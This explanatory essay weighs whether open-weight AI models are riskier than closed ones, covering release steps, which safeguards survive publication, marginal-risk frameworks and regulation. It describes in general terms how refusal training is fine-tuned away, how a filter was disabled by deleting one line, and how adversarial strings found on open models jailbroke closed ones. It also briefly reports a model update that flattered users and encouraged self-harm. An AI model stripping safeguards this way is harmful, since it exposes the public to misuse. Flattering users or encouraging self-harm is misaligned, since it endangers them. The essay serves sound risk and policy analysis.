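# Whether open source AI is riskier than proprietary AI, and how the answer depends on context

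## What open, open-weight and closed AI systems are

The developer of a closed, or proprietary, artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps the model on its own computers and lets customers use it through an interface. The developer of an open system publishes the model for anyone to download. Some people think publishing a model adds risk, some think it reduces risk, and others think neither kind of system is inherently riskier, because the risk depends on who uses a system, where, and for what.

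### What a person gets with the weights

The disagreement is largely about weights. Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, webs of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths, and a weight is a number that records the strength of one connection. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far that output is from the right one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats over an enormous body of data. The model gains its abilities through this process rather than having them written in by hand, and they are stored in the weights, which fit in a set of files. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the finished weights can use the model and pay only for the hardware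 to run it.

Customers of a closed model never hold the model's files. They send requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. The developer can read the requests and answers, change the model at any time, refuse a customer or end the service.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines (self-hosting), where the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, for instance to teach it a neglected language or to stop it refusing dangerous requests. They can share copies of the result and keep it permanently. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this permanence with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found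 that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. OpenAI can't replace downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) argues for open release but counts the lack of any recall or forced update among its drawbacks.

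Using these powers takes hardware and expertise. The Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for running it at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, adds that fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Many people who are free to run such a model themselves pay someone else to do it.

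### The steps between closed and open

There are several forms of release between keeping a model inside the laboratory and publishing it with full details of how it was made. The table follows Bengio and colleagues' scale, with one step added for access by invitation.

| Step | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer's staff use the model | Flamingo (Google) |
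| Vetted access | Organisations that the developer has chosen can use it | Mythos (Anthropic) |
| Application only | Anyone can use it, through one app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Paid programming interface (API) | Customers can build it into their own software | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Customers can also train a variant, on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
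| Open weights | Anyone can download, run, alter and copy it | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) |
| Full open source | The same, with training code and an account of the data, and no limits on use | Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) |

Flamingo is an old example of a model that nobody outside its developer can use, but companies have little reason to advertise such models. More recently, Anthropic chose not to release Mythos to the public because of its cyberattack abilities (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

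For Zhang, the main distinction is between open-weight systems and less open ones. Until the weights are released, a developer can still update filters, watch for abuse, revoke access or shut the system down. After release, the developer can do none of these things to the copies in circulation, so the model cannot be made closed again.

GLM-5.3 moved from closed to open-weight in stages. Z.ai presented the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, saying it had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested it first, and access through an API followed. Z.ai released the weights on the hosting site Hugging Face on 28 August, after what IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes as two extra weeks of safety evaluation. "The risk of GLM-5.3" therefore meant the risk of a closed system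 at the start of those two weeks and of an open-weight one at the end, though the model's abilities were much the same.

### Why most "open source" models are not open source

In ordinary software, "open source" has a settled meaning, and the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains it, published a counterpart for AI in October 2024, the *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Under this definition an AI system is open source if its terms leave everyone free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little without the right materials, so the definition also lists what a developer must supply:

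- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system;
- information about the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

Developers usually fail to meet the definition's data requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the required information about data. Licences are the other common obstacle. GLM-5.3's licence permits commercial use and fine-tuning, but a firm with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a security review before it offers the model as a service. This conflicts with the freedom to use a system without asking permission. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because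 of missing components, unsuitable terms or both, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Smaller projects are often less clear about their terms. About half of the Hugging Face models examined in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* had no licence, so users have to guess what they may do.

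Some models meet a strict standard of openness. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* (2026) describes how two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre document the data, code, weights and methods behind the Apertus model. The American research institute Ai2 offers the same kind of traceability in *Olmo 3* (2025).

Some critics think the definition is too lax because it lets developers withhold training data they cannot legally share, as long as they describe it in detail. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that a stricter rule would keep open source AI out of fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing records, and that people who modify a trained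 model do not necessarily work from the original data.

The missing training data matters for risk because it limits inspection. Someone with only the weights can test what a model does but has trouble finding out why. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites a study of Olmo in which researchers put new information into the training data and then observed how the model memorised or forgot it. Outsiders cannot run this experiment with the weights alone. However, full openness gives the developer no more control over how a model is used. The definition has no safety terms, and because it requires freedom to use a system for any purpose, a licence cannot forbid harmful purposes. A developer loses control of a model once its weights are published, whatever else is released with them, so most writing about the risks of "open source AI" is about open-weight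 models.

### Which safeguards survive publication

A safeguard is anything that stops or detects harmful use. Developers of leading closed models combine several, and publication affects each differently.

| Safeguard | How it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Developers remove hazardous material before the model can learn it | Survives, though a user can supply the missing information later |
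| Refusal training | Developers train the model to turn down harmful requests | Survives in part: it is in the weights, and a user can train it away |
| Tamper-resistant training | Developers try to make the model's safety training costly to undo | Survives in part; current methods often fail |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs screen requests and answers | Lost as a control, since a user can switch them off |
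| Monitoring | The developer looks for patterns of abuse | Lost |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer decides who may use the model | Lost, unless a hosting company applies its own |
| Labels on AI-made content | The service marks text, images or sound as artificial | Mostly lost; a user can strip or omit them |
| Patches and withdrawal | The developer corrects the model or takes it offline | Lost for copies that people already have |

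Whether a safeguard survives the release of a model's weights depends on where it sits. Filters, monitoring and identity checks belong to the service around the model, so people who download the weights can run the model without them. Refusals are trained into the weights, so they come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can modify them to remove the refusals. Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard because fine-tuning can restore a suppressed ability far more easily than it can create one the model never had.

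Casper and colleagues add measures to take before, during and after release. A developer can tamper with its own model before publishing it to find out what an attacker could get from it, and can open access in stages to learn from early use. After release, researchers can follow where a model has spread by tracing which models in circulation descend from it.

A safeguard that any user can remove does not stop a determined attacker, but it still has some value. Tse and colleagues note that a filter program published alongside the weights helps honest users avoid accidents and deters unskilled attackers.

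### "Open" describes the release

All of this applies to people who run the weights themselves, but many users of open-weight models go through a company's interface, as they would with a closed model. That company can screen requests, keep logs and ban accounts. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said in August 2026 that it had given GLM-5.3 systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. All three safeguards can apply to customers of Z.ai's own service, but someone who downloads the weights gets only the training and can undo it.

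People often use open-weight models through other people's servers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to whichever company hosts a given model, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count. That figure leaves out self-hosting, which no one can measure well. Still, it shows that "open" describes how a developer released a model, not how a particular person uses it. A hosting company may also run an open-weight model without filters, so customers have to ask what safeguards the host has in place.

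The term "closed" has a similar limit, because a closed model's weights could be stolen. The thieves could then remove its safeguards as freely as if the developer had published the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025, though they judged that security at some companies might not withstand sophisticated attackers.

### Whose risk, and compared with what

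Bengio and colleagues define the marginal risk of an open release as the risk it adds to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If free chatbots already write convincing scam emails, another open-weight model that can do so adds very little risk, but one that finds software flaws no other available tool can find would add a good deal. The comparison needs an agreed baseline, which Zhang observes is often difficult to establish.

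It also matters who bears the risk. Deployer's risk is the harm that an organisation may suffer or cause through its own use of a model. A hospital that summarises patient notes with an open-weight model on its own servers keeps the records on site, but it takes on any flaws in the model and must install corrections itself. Third-party risk is the harm that strangers may do with a model once it is available to them. A criminal can download the same model as the hospital, train it to stop refusing harmful requests and use it to write malware, and the hospital can't prevent this, however careful it is. An open-weight model can therefore be the safer choice for the hospital even if publishing it was a mistake.

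### The main routes to harm

The argument over open weights is mostly about deliberate misuse, including fraud, sexual imagery made without consent, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. People can misuse closed models in all these ways too, but the developers have some chance of noticing.

AI models can cause harm without anyone intending it, as when someone relies on a fact a model invented or faulty code it wrote. Tse and colleagues describe additional accident risks from open weights. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's safety training without the user's knowledge, and a flaw in a popular open model passes into every application that developers build on it. The developer of a closed model can correct such a flaw for all its customers at once, while the developer of an open model depends on people installing the new version.

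Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Tse and colleagues leave this danger out of their framework for open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Z.ai, which publishes open weights, has an interest in that judgement, but the point is fair, because a system can escape its developer's control before anyone decides whether to publish it.

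Concentration of power is the danger that a few companies or governments come to control a technology on which everyone else depends. This concern applies mainly to closed systems. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says one potential benefit of open models is that more people can use and develop AI without relying on a handful of wealthy technology companies. It also lists as a risk that hostile states and criminals have the same access.

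## The view that neither kind is riskier in itself

On this view, the risk of an AI system depends on what it can do, who uses it, what they want and what obstacles they face. Making the weights public changes these factors in some settings and barely matters in others, so neither open nor closed AI is riskier in general. People who hold this view usually don't claim that the two are equally risky.

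### What supporters of the view claim

LeadDev, a site for software engineers, quotes Lambert of the research institute Ai2 as saying that "there are different risks from open and closed models". SIIA (2024), a trade group for software companies, told the US government that openness "is but one factor" in judging risk. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), Ben Brooks told an Australian government department that a model is one component of a larger system, and that the system's risks depend on more than the model.

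The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, called a Stanford policy brief "a big bunch of nails in the coffin" of the idea that open models are more dangerous than closed ones. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models at the time.

These statements mix two claims. The equal-risk claim is that open and closed systems carry the same amount of risk. The no-ranking claim is only that neither kind is riskier in every context, and it can be true when the equal-risk claim is false. Suppose hospitals cause 3 units of harm a year through leaked records when they use a closed model, but only 1 unit when they run an open model on their own servers. Suppose also that people who make sexual images of others without consent cause 2 units of harm a year with a closed model and 5 with an open one. Neither model is riskier in both settings, so the no-ranking claim holds. But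 the equal-risk claim is false, because the harms differ in each setting and in total, with 6 units for the open model and 5 for the closed one.

The total risk across settings matters because a developer cannot publish weights to hospitals alone. Tse and colleagues point out that an open-weight release reaches ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-funded groups all at once, with no way to exclude any of them. A hospital choosing a model can consider just its own setting, but a developer deciding whether to publish, or a government deciding whether to allow it, has to add up the risks in every setting.

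Lambert, SIIA and Brooks all support the no-ranking claim. LeCun's remark sounds stronger, but the brief he was praising said only that evidence of added risk from open models "remains quite limited". Limited evidence is a reason to doubt that open models are riskier, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal, especially if few people have looked for it. Tse and colleagues come closest to claiming equal risk, but only for loss of control and systemic risks (dangers to society as a whole). They say they will revise this view if new evidence appears. For deliberate misuse, they want stricter limits on open-weight models than on closed ones.

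One argument for this view is that many harms come from how capable and available a model is, rather than from its openness. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites work that reaches this conclusion because people also misuse popular proprietary models on a large scale. That misuse is a good reason not to assume that a closed model is safe. However, availability and openness are hard to separate, because publishing a model's weights makes it permanently available to everyone.

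The personal newsletter EHO Musings offers an engineer's version of the argument, using a formula its author worked out in conversation with a chatbot. In the formula, risk rises with a system's reasoning ability, tools, authority and connections, and falls with containment, monitoring and enforcement of rules. The newsletter concludes that the availability of weights is a small part of the overall risk. That may be true for a company that sets up its own monitoring around an open model. But a criminal who downloads the same weights can run them with no monitoring or rules, so the formula gives a much higher third-party risk.

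### A way to measure what openness adds

Saying that the risk depends on context is not much use without specifying which parts of the context matter. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to specify them. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which people build many applications. Its 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models, and academics at Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere.

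They set out to assess marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as web search. Marginal risk can be enormous, as it would be for the first model to give amateurs a working recipe for a weapon.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats. They tested earlier studies against it, including Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, in which a scammer sends an email tailored to a particular person. The steps are listed below, with the researchers' verdicts on Hazell's study.

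1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources and how. Hazell describes unskilled scammers who plan a campaign and leave the writing to a language model. Kapoor and colleagues found this clear.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Hazell gives examples of successful phishing but doesn't estimate how much damage it does to society.
3. Examine the existing defences. Email services and operating systems already block many scams, and the study says little about how well they work.
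4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Here that would mean showing that open models help scammers get past those defences. The study doesn't examine this.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Hazell discusses using AI to detect scams, but not whether existing protections are strong enough or what more they would need.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The study doesn't discuss, for example, its assumption that existing defences will fail, or the possibility that scam emails were already cheap to write without AI.

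The third and fourth steps matter most. If mail filters catch scams by checking the sender and the links, a better-written message may get no further than a clumsy one, but if they look for clumsy wording, a language model could help scammers a lot. Even then, the added risk of an open model depends on what a closed one would have refused. A closed model might not refuse a scammer's request for a friendly email to an accountant, because the request looks much the same as one from a colleague.

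Kapoor and colleagues assessed one study for each of seven kinds of misuse.

| Misuse | What the study showed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | How unskilled scammers could use a model | Whether the emails would get past existing protections |
| Cyberattacks | Some existing defences, such as rewards for reporting flaws | Specific attackers, and a comparison with closed models or the internet |
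| Disinformation | Models make propaganda cheaper to write | Whether the propaganda works, and what it costs to spread |
| Biological weapons | How untrained people might obtain dangerous pathogens | A comparison with what the internet already offers |
| Voice-cloning scams | The threat and the study's own assumptions | A direct comparison with closed models or other technology |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | Open models drove growth in the services that make them | A comparison with closed models or tools such as Photoshop |
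| Child sexual abuse images | All six steps | Nothing |

Six of the seven studies were therefore incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stress that these studies are not necessarily wrong, but that they could not by themselves show that open models increase risk. Some were not designed to compare open models with anything else. The one complete study, on child sexual abuse images, found added harm. Most of the computer-generated images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, and users had disabled the watermarking meant to identify its output.

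Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models on systems they knew better. A closed model offered little extra protection, because requests to find flaws are often legitimate. When they showed the same faulty code to the closed ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2, both models found the error.

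Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. But anyone could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, then share it for people with no expertise to use. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, so it was too late to stop them spreading. The researchers thought it more practical to act against the fine-tuned models and the sites that distributed the images.

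These results support the no-ranking claim and contradict the equal-risk claim. The loss of control over published weights was the same in both cases, but it added little risk in one and a lot in the other. Neither case showed open models to be safer, though the framework wasn't designed to show that. It measures added misuse and leaves out the benefits of openness and the drawbacks of keeping a model closed, and Kapoor and colleagues say it can't settle whether to release a model. It also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

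The survey is out of date. It dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and covers studies from 2019 and 2023. Its low rating for software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not shift the balance sharply towards attackers. In 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because it had become unexpectedly good at finding flaws. Such a model needs a new assessment, which the survey's framework can still guide.

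### How governments have used the idea

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a report that President Biden had ordered on open-weight models. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the models then available. Most of the businesses and campaign groups that commented had urged the agency to consider marginal risk, which the US Chamber of Commerce called "context-specific".

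In NTIA's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- large foundation models with public weights pose more of it than similar models without public weights;
- large foundation models pose more of it than smaller models or other technology, such as search engines;
- future open-weight models would pose more of it than those already released.

The purpose was to avoid singling out open models for strict rules when other systems pose similar risks. The agency added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model. It thought that both open and proprietary models pose risks that need to be managed, perhaps in different ways.

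The report's advice rested more on a lack of evidence than on a finding that open models were safe. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risk. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release, when restricting it no longer works. The agency proposed watching for early warnings, especially in leading closed models, since open ones were likely to match them within months or years. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* keeps the option of restricting some classes of model weights in the future.

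Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that the effect of a release depends on context. It adds, however, that developers of open-weight models should run the same risk assessments as developers of closed ones, plus further tests that account for fine-tuning by users.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more lenient towards some open models. Developers who publish a model under a free and open source licence, along with its weights and information about its architecture and use, need not prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires for other general-purpose models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models, open or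 closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

The Act therefore sets its main threshold by scale, a rough sign of capability, and treats open and closed models alike above it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and can't be reduced in a less burdensome way.

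The same rules can burden open developers more than proprietary ones. Kapoor and colleagues warned that open developers may find it impossible to comply with rules that make them responsible for how others use a model, because they can't see or stop that use. This can be an argument for exempting open developers or for not letting them publish the most dangerous models, and the marginal risk framework doesn't determine which is right.

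### When the baseline moves

If marginal risk is measured against whatever exists today, the baseline changes with every release, and small increases can add up to a large one even if none of them looks serious.

Suppose a government blocks any release that raises risk by more than 10% over the current level. Ten developers then publish models one after another, each raising risk by 5%. Every model passes, but the increases compound, leaving risk about 63% above its original level. If the government had measured from the original level, it would have blocked the second release, because two increases of 5% compound to 10.25%.

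The problem applies to closed models too, but it is worse for open ones because their developers can't withdraw them. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the problem a "boiling frog" scenario and warned that it could lead someone to release an unacceptably dangerous technology without noticing the danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one, calling this "a slippery slope".

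The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can get around any such limit by splitting a large increase in risk into smaller steps. The total also rises faster with more developers. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, together they add about 10%. The post compares this to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which would still be unacceptable even if a second laboratory were just as careless.

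A reader's reply to the post shows that a small marginal risk doesn't mean the total risk is small. The reader imagines that each AI developer has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and that whoever does so first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%. A third raises it to 89.28%, an increase of less than 3 percentage points. The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to less extreme dangers.

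Companies already compare themselves with one another in this way. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined the safety policies that thirteen AI organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to the risk a model adds beyond rivals' models. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards after a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Microsoft's policy mentioned existing open-weight models as a point of comparison. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also appears to let companies compare their security measures with those of open models, though Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether they can do the same for safety measures.

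The risks of open and closed models are linked. An open-weight release could lead closed developers to relax their safeguards. The next open release would then seem to add less risk. The claim that neither kind is riskier could become true in this way, but only because closed models had become more dangerous.

### The case for comparing with what exists

Defenders of the practice reasonably reply that if a dangerous model is already public, a second developer who spends heavily on safeguards for a similar one may make nobody safer, because a criminal will use the first. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's policy allowed weaker safeguards only where this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI promised to announce any such change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic said it would press the US government to regulate if a rival's conduct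 led Anthropic to lower its own safeguards.

The practice is also easier because it relies on comparisons rather than absolute estimates. Nobody has good statistics on AI-assisted pandemics, but testers can find out whether one model answers dangerous questions better than another. A rule that compares new models with a world before modern AI could block a harmless release because of dangers that older models had already created.

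Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is often a sensible measure but doubt that companies can safely measure it against competitors' models. A company may overestimate what a rival's model can do, or miss safeguards that the rival keeps secret. Even with perfect information, total risk could still rise. For example, a chatbot that gives bad advice about suicide will harm more people as more people use it, and someone may be able to use two models together for a dangerous task that neither could do alone. They observe that no aviation regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

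The reply is therefore strongest when the same criminals can already get an equally capable model without safeguards, and weaker when a release would bring in new users or new abilities.

The 63% calculation also has a weakness, because it assumes that defences do not improve. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after each release, the risk would end slightly below where it started. Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step is meant to account for such improvements. Finding out whether defences do keep pace requires tracking total risk.

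### Proposed repairs

One remedy is to specify the baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers often don't specify which they use, and ask them to do so and to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, describes a similar choice between historical standards set at a particular time and marginal assessments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies still use many different baselines.

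It makes sense to report risk against both a moving baseline and a fixed one. The moving baseline helps to show whether blocking the next release would make a difference, but a government that used it alone could miss a steady rise in risk. The fixed baseline shows how far risk has risen since the chosen date. A government that used only that one could waste effort on models whose abilities were already widely available.

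A second repair is to state an increase in risk in absolute terms, such as expected deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper also recommends that the baseline specify whether it includes competitors' current or expected models. If every company's baseline includes the reckless things it expects others to do, each has an excuse to do them first. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* proposes setting a limit on the total risk that society will tolerate and checking each small addition against it.

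Tse and colleagues turn marginal risk into a set of triggers for open-weight developers. The amount of scrutiny depends on how a model compares with the best closed ones:

| Compared with the best closed models | Scrutiny |
|---|---|
| More capable | The most intensive tests before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| About equal | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
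| Well below | Simpler tests and self-regulation by the open source community |

They also want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after a significant change to its training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. For example, a model that passed its tests as a hosted service would need new tests before its weights became public.

The comparison with closed models also changes over time. As the best closed models improve, an open model can qualify for lighter scrutiny even if it is more dangerous than anything that existed a few years earlier. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by keeping absolute "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and by asking developers to review the cumulative effect of past releases. Where the lines fall also depends on society's defences, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year might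 be acceptable later if laboratories that make DNA to order had begun to screen every request.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar tiered system, in which a developer opens a model further only after showing that doing so is safe in the circumstances. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the NTIA report and AI Frontiers put it on those who want restrictions. All three accept that risk depends on context, but they disagree about what to do when nobody has measured the risk.

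## The view that open weights are riskier

Most people who hold this view agree that an AI system's risk depends on its context. They argue that a developer who has published a model's weights can no longer respond if the context turns out to be bad. The claim compares two ways of releasing the same model, so it allows for some open models being safer than some closed ones. For example, a small open model that summarises text is safer than a closed one that can break into company networks.

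### The irreversibility argument

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, gave an early statement of the argument, which has changed little since. It runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.
2. Nobody can watch how people use the copies, ban a user who does harm, or correct a flaw that comes to light later.
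3. The developer of a closed model keeps all these powers.
4. Therefore a model is riskier with open weights than behind an interface.

Nobody seriously disputes that copies of released weights are permanent, and there is strong evidence that users can remove safeguards. Seger and colleagues reported that deleting one line of code disabled the safety filter of the image model Stable Diffusion. Training a model not to refuse requests takes more skill, but an unskilled user can use a model that someone else has modified. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. Developers have tried to make models resist such training, but according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 training examples can undo the protection.

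Licences do little to make up for the lack of monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade. Casper and colleagues add that several parties in different countries often alter an open model in turn. Any of them could plant a hidden harmful behaviour, and it may be hard to establish who was responsible.

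Attackers have more reason than other users to refuse a safety update, but even users who mean no harm may refuse one. An update to ordinary software usually helps the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone who makes nude art with an image generator and so has a reason to keep the old version.

A danger discovered after a model's release can last longer if the weights are public. Suppose that three months after release, testers find that the model gives reliable help with a chemical weapon. The developer of a closed model can block those answers the same day. If the weights are public, the danger lasts until society has some other defence against the weapon, which might take years. A developer can also start with a closed release and publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong, but can't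 withdraw them once they are public.

Publishing one model's weights can also make other models easier to attack. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to search directly because they can be monitored.

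The argument is weakest where it assumes that closed developers have control over their models' use. That control reduces risk only if they exercise it and the safeguards work. If anyone can get a closed model to answer a dangerous question, the public is little safer than with an open one, though the developer can at least improve the filter quickly.

### Why ordinary software may be a poor guide

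Seger and colleagues accept that publishing ordinary software makes it safer, because more people look for flaws and fix them, but they doubt that this common argument for openness applies to highly capable AI models. They draw on work by Shevlane and Dafoe about publications that could help both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether either side would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, how many people will help to find solutions, whether good solutions exist, and how easily those solutions spread.

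Ordinary software does well on these tests. Attackers can often find a flaw without seeing the code, a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Researchers may not understand an AI model well enough to find the cause of a failure. Their fixes tend to be partial, and automatic updates don't reach downloaded copies. Some solutions lie outside the model, as when a society has to change how it checks identities because voices have become easy to fake.

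Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance varies with the model and its use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point about biology in a July 2026 statement. He fears that a capable enough model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. In that situation, attackers would have the advantage even if defenders had the same model.

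### A publisher opens every context at once

The claim that neither open nor proprietary AI is riskier in every context helps a hospital choose a model for its own use. But publishing a model's weights makes them available in every context at once, including the riskiest, so whoever publishes them can't defend that decision by saying that the risk depends on context.

Suppose a million people use a model and ten of them want to attack a water company. If the model is closed, its developer might catch eight of them, leaving two with access, whereas all ten would have access if the weights were public. The average risk per user is tiny in both cases because only these ten people would use the model to cause harm.

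The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) makes this argument under the heading "Bad Actors Have Access By Default". It criticises Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which proposes defences such as filters that block answers about biological weapons. The post objects that nearly all of these defences assume dangerous people won't have the weights. The author supports open source in general and doesn't want to regulate open models today, but sees no plan for when they become extremely dangerous.

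Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had offered an answer in an earlier exchange with the same author. Kokotajlo thought that by the time an open model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, the owners of far more powerful closed systems would probably find the terrorists and stop them. The author replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of people who use open models. Few AI leaders defend such surveillance in public, and no single country could impose it on the others.

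A publisher can't list in advance the contexts in which its model will be used. People apply a general-purpose model to tasks that nobody assessed, fine-tune it, or connect it to other tools, and each of these can bring new abilities. Zhang says that downloaded models can end up in uses beyond the developer's "visibility, influence, or intent", which makes what the developer does before release more important.

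The argument shows that anyone who publishes a model's weights has to account for the worst context in which it could be used, but not that open weights are riskier overall than a closed model, because publication also allows good uses, including building defences. Publishing a model that can do little damage even in the worst hands adds almost no risk, so most people who make the argument apply it only to models with dangerous abilities.

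### Who holds the view, and how strongly

Seger and colleagues thought open release had done more good than harm up to 2023, but they warned that some of the models they expected soon would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They said such a model might become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved.

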